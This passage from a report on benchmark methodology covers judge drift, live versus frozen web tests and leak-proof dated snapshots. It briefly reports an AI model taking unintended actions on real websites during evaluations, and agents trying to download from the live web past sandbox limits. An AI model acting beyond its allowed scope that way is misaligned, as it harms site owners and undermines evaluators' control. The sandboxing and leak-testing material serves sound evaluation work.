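The proportions may not hold either. Suppose the new judge is stricter only about answers that give the right fact but add an unsupported claim. The old agent wrote 40 such answers, and they account for the whole net loss of 12 passes. If the newer model writes only 10, it will lose about three passes, or 1.5 points, so adding six points would make its score too high. Newer models' answers often differ from older models' in length, style and typical mistakes. A correction based only on an old model's answers is therefore least reliable for newer models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

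When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge, the average score on the main set of proposals fell by only 0.11 standard deviations. But the new judge scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher, so shifting every score by the same amount would widen the gap between the two judges for one of those groups.

A correction can work for averages and still fail for individual answers. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the scores from each version of Claude Sonnet, and the false 133-point decline almost disappeared. The same kind of correction greatly improved the scores from Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, but the corrected scores still put 26% of essays on the opposite side of a 600-point pass mark from the human scores.

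If the team does need a correction, it should include answers from several models, both weak and strong, in the bridging run and report the uncertainty. Errors build up over successive bridging runs. In the invented test, the uncertainty is about four points either way after one run and about six after two.

### Choosing a scorer

| Scorer | What keeps it constant | Main weakness | Where it works best |
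|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The team's own code | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Names, dates, numbers and code |
| Open-weight judge | Stored parameters, prompt and software | May not separate strong models | Longer answers over many years |
| Hosted judge with bridging runs | Repeated comparisons with its predecessor | Silent changes, retirement and accumulated error | Answers that are too hard for other judges |
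| Human grading of a sample | Written guidelines and graded examples | Cost, and disagreement between graders | Checking the other scorers |

A fixed rule is the easiest scorer to preserve, and a team can often use one for more questions by asking for a single name or number. But using the same rule every time doesn't necessarily make the scoring fair. In the 2023 test of GPT-4's coding, for example, formatting marks affected the scores.

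An open-weight judge can handle more varied answers. In Sunkavalli's study, the three judges from Meta and Qwen correlated with human scores at 0.49 to 0.53, not far below the best proprietary model's 0.56, so keeping a downloadable judge needn't reduce accuracy much. The bigger risk is that the models under test improve until the judge can't tell them apart. When Sprigler and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to grade another of the mental health benchmarks, it gave three different AI models a perfect average of 5.00 for overall quality. GPT-5 gave the same three models 4.84, 4.01 and 3.98. Llama 3.3 would be a stable judge for that test, but its scores couldn't show which of the three models was best.

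A hosted judge may be the only one that can grade difficult work, in which case the team has to plan for a bridging run each time the judge changes. Averaging repeated grades from the judge does not replace that run. Sunkavalli found that averaging made scores steadier but no more accurate, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples add little when they share the same errors.

Human graders can provide a reference point that doesn't depend on any provider, though they need training and clear guidelines. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained graders differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. In *MentalChat16K*, a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students ranked answers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is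 chance. A small human-graded sample also can't replace the main score, because if people grade 50 answers and pass 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

For the invented test, a combination makes most sense. The team can score short-answer questions with a fixed rule and the rest with an open-weight judge, and have people grade 50 of the answers at the start. If the open-weight judge agrees poorly with the human graders, the team can switch to a hosted judge for the questions the rule doesn't cover. Before adopting each successor to the hosted judge, the team can have it grade the same 50 answers and also do the full bridging run.

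## Choosing between the live web and a frozen copy

Even with a pinned model and a stable scorer, the agent in the invented test would depend on a search service and web pages that can change at any time. The team could keep testing on the live web or give the agent a frozen copy. Testing on the live web would measure how well the agent copes with current pages, but nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions. A later team could search the same frozen copy, but that copy would gradually stop resembling the web that people use.

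### The designs in use

Some benchmarks send agents to real websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and Mind2Web-Live has 542 tasks with fixed rules for grading. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks, but they are much longer. On a sample of 30, people averaged 18 minutes and 110 pages per task.

The original Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and uses recorded pages instead of the live web. It stores the pages along one route through each task, and the model has to predict the next action at each step.

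Other benchmarks run on websites that the tester hosts. WebArena has 812 tasks on four such sites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build the sites. One agent planned each task, another built a website for it, and a third added pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. A fourth followed the intended solution in a real browser to check whether it worked, and 934 of 1,260 tasks passed. Each finished site is a set of files that needs no outside service.

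An evaluation can also replace web search with a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 web pages for one set of questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers search over two general collections, one of about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one of more than 180 million documents from late 2024. The search rankings stay the same from run to run. An agent can also fetch the stored text of a page, so a reader can check a citation after the live page has changed. DeepResearchGym's server is an outside service that could close, but the code is public, so a team can run the search on its own computers.

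| Design | What stays constant | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live sites | The wording of the tasks and the grading method | Repeatable conditions |
| Recorded pages | Every page and the expected action on it | Other valid routes, because the copy contains only one |
| Self-hosted or generated sites | The pages, their data and how the site responds | The variety of real sites and, in WebArena, their pop-ups and delays |
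| Fixed document collection | The pages, and their ranking if the search program is fixed too | Forms, maps, interactive pages and anything published later |

### How live tests decay

Yuan and colleagues cite two measurements of how quickly web tasks go out of date. Mind2Web-Live found that 12% of the Mind2Web tasks it sampled had expired within a year. Online-Mind2Web, a later project, found nearly half of the original tasks outdated within two years. A steady loss of 12% a year would add up to only 23% after two years, so either the loss sped up or the two projects counted differently.

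Maintainers can remove expired tasks, as *Back to Basics* did with WebVoyager, or they can replace them. *Mind2Web 2* says it will review its tasks regularly and replace broken ones with others of similar complexity. Replacement keeps a benchmark usable but makes its scores harder to compare. Suppose maintainers replace 30 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, and an agent that solved 60% of the removed tasks solves 80% of the new ones. Its overall score rises by three points even though the agent hasn't improved. Maintainers should therefore also report the score on the unchanged tasks.

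Anti-bot checks also cause errors in live tests, and they may affect some agents more than others. An agent that opens many pages to check its answer sends more requests than one that gives up early, so it may be blocked more often. A live test could then underrate the more thorough agent.

Live tests can also affect the sites they use. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

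### The case for live sites

The main argument for live testing is that old copies misrepresent current websites. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIVEWEB-IE* on web extraction, in which a program pulls particular facts out of a page. They took 100 pages that researchers had saved in the early 2010s and found the same pages on the live web in November 2025. They kept only pages where the required fact was unchanged, so only the layout and the rest of the page could have changed.

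Four methods used a language model to write extraction rules for each site. With GPT-4o, the three that relied on the page's code scored an average of 15 points lower on the new pages, on a 100-point measure that accounts for both missed and wrong facts. The fourth, the researchers' own, also used screenshots and lost 8 points. The results for Qwen-2.5-72B were similar.

An old copy can therefore make a system look much better than it would on current pages. But the four methods ranked in the same order on the old and new pages with both models, so the old copy still showed which method was best. The gap of more than a decade is also extreme, and a two-year-old copy would probably distort the scores less.

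For their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues use live pages but choose tasks whose answers are unlikely to change, such as finding the result of the 2022 World Cup final. They avoid tasks like "Extract logo information for all seasons", because each new season changes the answer. The layout can then change without making the reference answer wrong.

This approach leaves out questions about current prices or availability, which *Mind2Web 2* includes. At least 57 of its 130 tasks have answers that change over time. Most of the AI systems it tested did worse on these tasks than on the rest, but people and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites through a browser, did about as well or better. A frozen copy would hide this difference, because an agent wouldn't need up-to-date information to answer correctly.

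To cope with changing answers, *Mind2Web 2* gives the agent a goal without requiring a particular website or sequence of clicks. A grading program checks whether the answer meets the task's criteria and whether the cited page supports it. If a product's price changes, the agent can report the new price and still pass. This keeps the tasks usable for longer, but the grading program relies on OpenAI's o4-mini, a hosted model that can itself change or disappear.

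Gill, Ishmam et al. (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, also chose the live web for their benchmark, in which agents research a subject and produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. They argue that freezing a selection of pages would remove much of the difficulty of finding good sources. They rejected the Internet Archive's copies because the archive limits how quickly search agents can request pages and its copies of niche sites are often broken. They tried to write tasks that rely on facts available from several sites. The invented test would also be less fragile if each of its facts appeared on more than one site, but the team would have to check that the sites agreed.

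### The same tasks on six web designs

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) sought a compromise between the live web and a frozen copy. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. The first five range from early to modern web styles, and the sixth is a simpler layout. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every design, so a change in an agent's score between designs must come from the design or from chance.

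Agents that worked from screenshots were more sensitive to the design than agents that read the page as text. The success rate of Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between its best and worst designs when it read text, and by 19 points when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. People succeeded on 97% of tasks in every design.

The table shows the success rates (%) of two models that used labelled screenshots.

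| Model | Design 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

Gemma did better on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the other three, so a benchmark that froze only one design could have ranked either model first. The gap on any one design is uncertain because each has only about 100 test tasks, but the overall pattern suggests that a frozen copy may not preserve rankings.

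Training on a single design made the problem worse. When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a text model, on the oldest design, it scored 23.0% on that design, but its score on the modern one fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training it on the first five designs instead raised its score on the sixth, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. If developers train agents on a frozen benchmark's sites, high scores may therefore show only that the agents have learned those sites.

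All the models in these experiments were small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and the strongest agents may be less sensitive to design. The invented agent mostly reads text, so layout changes should matter less to it than to an agent that books flights from screenshots.

### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test with 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question might give a research publication's subject, its date and details about its three authors, and ask for the title. OpenAI released the questions and answers but not the pages that support them, so Chen and colleagues had to use the questions and answers to find supporting pages.

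They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages for every clue. It failed on 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't save every page o3 had cited, which left 1,005.

Fourteen students then checked these questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed. The rejected questions included 42 that needed distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous answers. In spot checks, the students agreed with each other more than 80% of the time.

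A collection with only the supporting pages would have made searching too easy. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, sent these to Google, and saved up to 100 results from each. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6 supporting pages and 76 distracting pages per question.

To check that the collection contained enough evidence, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly. People reviewed the questions it missed and found that they were answerable too.

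The process also changed the test by removing 436 of the original questions, or about a third. A question was more likely to be kept if o3 could find evidence for it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the kinds of pages o3 finds easily. The invented test would avoid some of this bias because the two pages that support each answer are already known. But checking 200 questions would take about 80 hours at the students' rate of roughly 24 minutes per question.

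### Separating the search tool from the agent

When an agent uses a commercial search service, a wrong answer could mean the service missed the right page or the agent didn't use it well. With a fixed collection, researchers can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a standard method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. They also tested each agent without search.

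| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Replacing BM25 with the better search tool raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled the scores of both Claude models. It also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both Claude models and GPT-4.1 when they all used BM25, but lost to all three when they used the better tool. If a commercial search service improved its ranking formula between two live tests, the order of the models could change even if the models and web pages stayed the same.

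Scores also depend on how the agent reads its search results. In the main experiments, the search tool returned only the beginning of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. In a separate experiment, a second model re-sorted the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them, and the score rose to 47.1%. A team that freezes its pages therefore also has to keep the search program, the number of results and the amount of text the agent sees the same. Otherwise, two people using the same collection could get very different scores.

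BrowseComp-Plus will soon need a new judge because OpenAI is about to retire its current one, GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave consistent results, so it could replace GPT-4.1 after a bridging run.

### Do frozen scores match live scores?

BrowseComp-Plus reports one direct comparison between the live web and a frozen copy. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its two scores on the frozen collection. This suggests that the frozen test isn't far easier or harder than the live one, but a comparison using one model and one search service can't show whether models would rank in the same order on both.

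Ning and colleagues offer broader but less precise support. They report that systems for writing research reports performed about as well with DeepResearchGym's collections as with commercial search. A system could still find different facts or make different mistakes with each, even if its average quality is similar.

A collection of 100,000 pages is tiny compared with the web, so Chen and colleagues tested whether its size matters by adding about 9.7 million general web pages. With the meaning-based search tool, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and the score of SearchR1-32B, a model trained to search, fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Their conclusions about which tools and agents worked best didn't change. The small collection may therefore make scores somewhat too high but still be useful for comparisons.

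*CORE* (November 2026), a study of search agents, uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus that moves its questions to an independent collection of 553 million documents. A question is kept only if the new collection supports every step needed to answer it. *CORE* also uses the original 830 questions and 100,195 documents, more than a year after their release. This lets 2026 agents be tested under the same conditions as 2025 agents, which isn't possible with a live test.

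### When an agent finds the test's answers

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a test's published answers online while taking the test. Unlike training contamination, in which the model saw the answers during training, it can affect a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard academic questions. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and others, which found that 3% of the test's answers had leaked on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The figure could be higher if other sites were counted.

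In the invented test, a 3% leak would affect six questions. An agent that gets 62% of questions right would probably have answered about four of them anyway, so the leak would add about two correct answers, or one percentage point. That could decide a close comparison between two models. The leak would also favour agents that search more thoroughly, because they are more likely to find the leaked answers.

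An agent tested on the live web loses correct answers as pages disappear, but it may gain some as more people post the questions and answers online. These effects can offset each other, so the test may have changed even if the score stays at 62% for a year.

A team can keep its answers private to reduce the risk that an agent finds them online. *Mind2Web 2* publishes the grading programs for only 10 of its 130 tasks, and Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data in their generated sites. The team should also save every page the agent opens and search those pages for the wording of the questions. Blocking sites that host datasets helps too, but the team has to use the same blocklist in every run.

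A frozen collection keeps out anything published after the team saved it, but the saved pages may already contain leaks, and freezing them doesn't prevent training contamination. GPT-5 and o3 answered 26% and 20% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching, far more than the other models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained them on BrowseComp. Running each model without search, as they did, at least shows how much of its score might come from memory.

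### Choosing by purpose

To compare models over time, a team should use a frozen copy, so that a model released in 2027 can search the same pages with the same tool as one from 2025. A document collection is usually enough for agents that read text. Agents that click through websites need self-hosted sites, preferably in several designs, since a single design may favour one model.

A team that wants to measure how well an agent performs now should use the live web. It should report the dates of the run, count blocked pages separately, and avoid treating the score as directly comparable with one from another year. Someone deciding whether to buy a shopping agent needs to know whether it works on today's shops, and they couldn't learn that from even a perfect score on a copy from 2024.

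The team could run the invented test on both the live web and a frozen copy at each date. The frozen copy keeps the web constant while the hosted model changes, so comparing the agent's two scores can help explain a change in its performance. The open-weight baseline described earlier instead keeps one model constant while the web changes.

| Live score | Frozen score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
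| Falls | Steady | Pages have broken, sites are blocking the agent, or live search has got worse |
| Falls | Falls | The model or the judge has changed |
| Rises | Steady | Answers have leaked, or live search has improved |
| Steady | Falls | The model or the judge has changed, and leaks or better live search are hiding it |

These explanations apply only to changes larger than the normal variation between runs. If the team can't run both versions in full, it can run all 200 questions on the frozen copy and a random 50 on the live web, although 50 questions will reveal only large changes.

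The team would also have to replace the frozen copy every few years as the web changes. Each replacement would require a bridging run, in which the team tests the same agent on both the old and new copies.

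## Building a dated web snapshot and testing it for leaks

A snapshot is a stored copy of web pages as they stood on a stated date. The team needs one for the frozen version of the invented test. A snapshot leaks if it gives the agent the test's own answers or any information from after the snapshot's date, and leaks make the scores unreliable. They can raise a score by revealing the answers or lower it by supplying figures newer than those in the reference answers.

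Most research on leaks comes from forecasting tests. To avoid waiting months to check a forecast, researchers ask models about events that have already happened and let them search only for information that was available beforehand. A single later page can reveal the answer, so leaks have a large effect on these tests.

### Why a date filter is not a snapshot

The easiest way to imitate an older web is to use a search engine's date filter, such as Google's `before:` operator, which should return only pages from before a chosen date. But the filter affects only which pages appear in the results, so an agent that opens one gets its current version.

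*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much later information gets past search engines' date filters. The researchers took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and set the filter to the day each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers downloaded roughly 100 of the resulting pages from each search engine. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated every page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

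| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched people's ratings on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, and most of the mismatches were between neighbouring ratings. Leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, about 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because site owners had had longer to update the older pages. A test that relies on a date filter will therefore leak more each year.

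To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²

over all the questions, so lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 when it received only pages without later information, no better than with no pages. When it received pages that leaked major information or the answer itself, it scored 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10).

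That gap exaggerates the effect on a typical test, because the researchers chose questions that had at least one revealing page and gave the model only the leaking pages, about five per question. A real agent would have to find these pages among dozens of others. If the 41% of questions with a revealing page improved by this much and the rest didn't improve, the overall score would go from 0.24 to about 0.19. That is still a big gain for a forecaster that started out barely better than always answering 50%.

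El Lahib and colleagues found four ways that later information got past the filters:

- Site owners update old pages. A database of North Korean missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new headlines. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates on pages can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
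- Missing events can be a clue. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which gave a strong hint about whether one would start by 2024.

A copy saved before the cutoff date blocks all four, because nobody can have added later information to it.

### Fixing the date and choosing the pages

The team should first choose a snapshot date that falls after someone has checked the reference answers and before the questions become public, so that no stored page can contain the questions. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, similarly requires anyone who runs its tasks with search to use a snapshot from before the tasks' release. In a forecasting test, the date must also fall after the models' training ended, since a snapshot can't remove what a model has already learned.

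A large crawl takes days, so the snapshot's date is the latest day a page could have been saved, and pages saved on different days may disagree. The team can save the 400 source pages at the start of the crawl and again at the end. If a page has changed in between, the team should recheck the reference answer that depends on it.

The 400 source pages aren't enough, because almost any search would then lead to an answer. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) stored thousands of pages for each of its 89 research tasks. The median ranged from about 10,000 pages for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence on a topic. Finding a single number took about 15,000, and at that rate the invented test would need some 3 million pages, or fewer if its questions share pages. BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection described earlier, has only about 120 pages per question, which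 would mean 24,000 pages for the invented test.

The team can find out how many pages the snapshot needs by running several different agents on the live web and saving every page their searches return. It then runs another agent that wasn't used to build the snapshot and counts how many of the pages that agent opens are already saved. If many are missing, the snapshot is too small or reflects the habits of the first agents.

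Another option is to start from a general archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) did this for FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions dated July 1, 2026. It combined 20.1 million English pages from CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites by the nonprofit Common Crawl, with 684 Wikipedia articles on subjects in the questions. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article with its date, so the snapshot could use the last version of each from before July 1.

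A general archive such as CC-News lets researchers write questions about a date that has already passed, whereas a crawl designed around particular questions has to happen before the cutoff. But CC-News lacks many company and government pages. If the hypothetical test asked about drug approvals or product specifications, the team would have to save those pages itself.

### Storing the pages

Web archives usually store pages in the WARC (Web ARChive) format, an international standard. A WARC file is a series of records. A response record contains a page's address, the time of capture and exactly what the server sent, usually with a checksum. A request record contains what the crawler asked for, which matters because some sites send different pages to phones or to visitors from other countries. If a page hasn't changed since an earlier capture, the crawler can write a short record that points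 to the old copy instead of storing the page again.

A separate index shows where each record is, so a program can find one capture among millions. Browserless' *Wayback Machine Snapshot Search* (2026) lists the fields that a lookup at the Internet Archive returns, including the address, capture time, file type, checksum and status code. The status code helps to find failed captures, but some sites send a CAPTCHA or a "page not found" message with the code for success. The team should therefore also look for very short pages and for many pages with the same text.

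Many sites use scripts to load their text after the page opens. A crawler that saves only the server's first response may get an almost empty page, so the team should capture pages with a real browser and record everything it downloads. The stored scripts may also fetch current content when someone opens the copy, putting new information into an old page, so the computer that displays the copies shouldn't have internet access.

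The hypothetical agent mostly reads text, so the team should extract each page's text once and store it with the version number of the extraction program. A newer version might drop a table that contains an answer. Keeping the WARC files as well lets the team correct extraction mistakes later.

### Ranking the results

The agent also needs a way to search the stored pages, and the order of the results can leak information even if every page is old. Suppose a question dated March asks which of 20 small drug companies a larger one will buy. By September, the purchase has made one of them well known, and a search engine puts its pages first. The agent reads only pages from before March, but their order points to the answer.

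Three recent systems handle ranking in different ways.

| System | Stored pages | What decides the order | Does the same search give the same results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetroSearch | Tens of thousands per question | Live Google search | Not always |
| FABench's archive | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | Its own index | Yes |
| Exa Snapshot | Old versions of pages from the past two decades | Exa's search engine | Only while Exa keeps its data and ranking the same |

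RetroSearch belongs to FutureSearch, a company that does research and forecasting with AI. RetroSearch sends the agent's search to Google and removes every result that isn't among its stored pages. This gives the agent a good search engine at little cost, but the results appear in the order Google ranks them today. RetroSearch's developers acknowledge that this order could reveal information from after the snapshot date. The same search can also give different results whenever Google changes its ranking.

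Some evidence suggests that leaks are a small problem. Bosse and colleagues found that agents did about as well with RetroSearch as on the live web. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts made with stored pages against forecasts made on the live web before the outcomes were known, and found similar results. A large leak should have made the stored-page forecasts look better. FutureSearch still uses the approach in the benchmark's third edition, which has 2,386 questions.

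FABench's archive avoids the problem by ranking pages with fixed rules and BM25, a word-matching method. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and Wang and colleagues calculate each word's rarity from pages saved before July 1, so later events can't affect the order. The same search also always returns the same results. For the invented test, the team could do this on its own computers. A search model that matches pages by meaning might find more, but if its developers trained it after the snapshot date, associations from later text could affect its ranking.

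The search company Exa (2026) launched Exa Snapshot, a commercial service, as a research preview on September 17. A user adds a date and time to a search, and the service returns results from the web as it was then. OWE-Bench uses it with a date of October 1, 2026. Cole and colleagues report a test of whether the service's ranking favours research papers and software packages that became prominent only after the cutoff. It favoured them slightly, about as much as live search does, so a service can return only old pages and still rank them using later information.

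*FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test that replays the news day by day, also lets agents find pages by going through dated folders of articles with ordinary file commands, which don't rank results by importance. This is slow with a large collection, but it could show whether an agent's answers depend on the ranking.

### Adding live pages through a filter

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that frozen snapshots cut agents off from most of the web. FABench tries to solve this by adding live pages to its archive. When an agent asks for ten results, the archive supplies five and a live search engine suggests up to five more. Before the agent sees a live page, it goes through these steps:

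1. A date filter narrows the search, and the program drops any page from a known prediction-market site, since market prices are themselves forecasts.
2. The program downloads the page and removes menus and advertisements. If it is a Wikipedia article, the program substitutes the last version before July 1, which needs no further check.
3. A reviewer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, removes leftover items such as lists of recommended articles and judges whether people could have read the remaining text before July 1. It can run two searches and read three other pages to settle an unclear date.
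4. If the page has later information or its date stays unclear, the program withholds all of it.

The agent never sees the search engine's own titles and summaries, because these may also reflect later events.

The reviewer doesn't see the forecasting question or its answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* also uses a filter on the live web, but that filter is given the answer, so it can remove legitimate evidence because the evidence is correct. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which the filter withheld an award-nomination forecast published two days before the announcement.

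FABench's reviewer withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages it checked in the runs that used only live search. This is about half the share of pages with later information that El Lahib and colleagues found on Google. The difference could be because FABench's cutoff was only months old and its reviewer removed new headlines before judging an article.

Wang and colleagues also had the reviewer check 3,087 pages twice, once with low and once with high reasoning effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages. The high-effort review found later information in only 14 pages (0.5%) that the low-effort review had passed. This suggests the reviewer is consistent, but it may not be accurate, because the same model did both reviews and could have missed the same leaks each time. The researchers could learn more by having people check a random sample of the pages that passed.

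Even a 0.5% error rate can let through many leaking pages when an agent searches a lot. In the runs that used only live search, the reviewer checked about 250 pages per question for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 31 for Claude Opus 5.5. At the error rate from the double review, about one leaking page per question would reach DeepSeek, compared with one every seven questions for Claude. Most of these pages wouldn't give away an answer, but DeepSeek would still have more chances to find one.

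### What the live pages added to FABench scores

Wang and colleagues tested eight models without search, with the archive, with screened live pages, and with both. They report a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
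| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

With the archive alone, models improved about four fifths as much as they did with both sources. Every page in the archive dates from before July 1, so leaked outcomes can't explain that improvement.

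All eight models did slightly better with screened live pages than with the archive. On the questions that every model answered, the average difference was 0.9 points, or roughly 0.008 on the Brier scale. This difference could come from leaks that the reviewer missed or from useful pages that the archive lacks. The results by subject suggest that the missing pages explain at least part of it. Live pages helped most in technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on a company's or regulator's own site, and made no clear difference in finance and economics, which news sites cover well. But technology, health and culture have only 16 to 27 questions each, and the difference was statistically clear only for health.

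Having both sources was no better than having live pages alone. Adding live pages raises the score by less than a point on average, and the test can then no longer be repeated exactly, because the search engine, the pages and the hosted reviewer model can all change. For the invented test, the team would do better to save more company and government pages and leave out the live web.

### Blocking other routes to the web

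The snapshot can't control what the agent sees if the agent can also reach the live web, so the team should run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no general internet access. In OWE-Bench, the search and page-reading tools run outside the sandbox, and every request includes the cutoff date. If the snapshot doesn't have a page, the tools never fetch the live version. Cole and colleagues checked the records of all 2,912 runs on their leaderboard and found that every attempt to download something from the command line had failed.

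A sandbox doesn't stop a hosted model's provider from searching the web on its own servers, so the team has to turn off any built-in search, as Wang and colleagues did for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Error messages can also leak information. If a tool reports that it withheld a page because the page contains later information, the agent learns that something happened. FABench returns the same message whether a page is withheld, blocked or missing. The harness, the program that runs the model, can also reveal the current date. In FABench, the harness for OpenAI's models added the run date to the model's input, so the model could infer that the "future" events in the questions might already have happened.

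### Testing the snapshot

Cole and colleagues report several tests of Exa Snapshot but don't make clear who ran them, and they cite Exa's own documentation for the ranking test. Other users should therefore run their own tests.

One test looked for 1,100 items created after the cutoff, and the service returned none of them. A leak rate of 0.3% would still produce that result about 4% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out rare leaks. It also can't detect changes made after the cutoff to pages that already existed.

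In a second test, which covered whole search sessions, the service returned content that was too new, or that the testers couldn't date, in 3 of 300 sessions about research papers and 1 of 300 about code libraries. Exa advertises the service for evaluations that "pages published later can't leak into", so these results fall slightly short of its promise. At the higher rate, the agent in the invented test would meet such content on about two of its 200 questions.

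Another check used Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The market price just before the cutoff reflects what people knew at the time, so a model that easily beats it may have had access to later information. On 150 questions, a model using the snapshot did about as well as the market. With only a filter on publication dates, the model's Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's.

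The comparison with the leaky filter is important because a large gap between the same model's results with the snapshot and with the filter is hard to explain without leaks. Comparing a model with the market doesn't settle whether the snapshot leaks, since a weak forecaster could match the market with the help of a few leaks, and a good one can sometimes beat it without any. In FABench, the best three models scored slightly above the market on 54 questions.

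The invented test asks about facts, so it can't use market prices. A year after the snapshot date, the team could write 50 extra questions about facts that have changed since then, such as who runs a certain company. An agent using the snapshot should give the old answers. If it gives a new one, the team can ask the same model without search to see whether it learned the fact in training. If none of the 50 answers is new, the true leak rate on such questions is probably below 6%.

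The team should also check that the snapshot contains enough evidence to answer the questions by giving a model the stored source pages, as BrowseComp-Plus did. If the model gets an answer wrong, the capture may have failed or the text extraction may have lost something.

### Renting a snapshot

A rented snapshot saves the team a lot of work, but it is another outside service. Exa could change its ranking, delete pages or close the product, which is still a research preview. Saving every response wouldn't solve this, because a new agent would write different searches.

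How much a snapshot service's closure matters depends on how much the test relies on search. OWE-Bench would lose little if Exa Snapshot closed. When Cole and colleagues ran five models with and without search, the average score barely changed, and the agents used search in only 13% of the runs where they had it. The invented test would stop working because every question requires the agent to look something up. If the team rents a snapshot, it should ask for permission to keep its own copy of the pages it needs.

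### Barriers to sharing and saving pages

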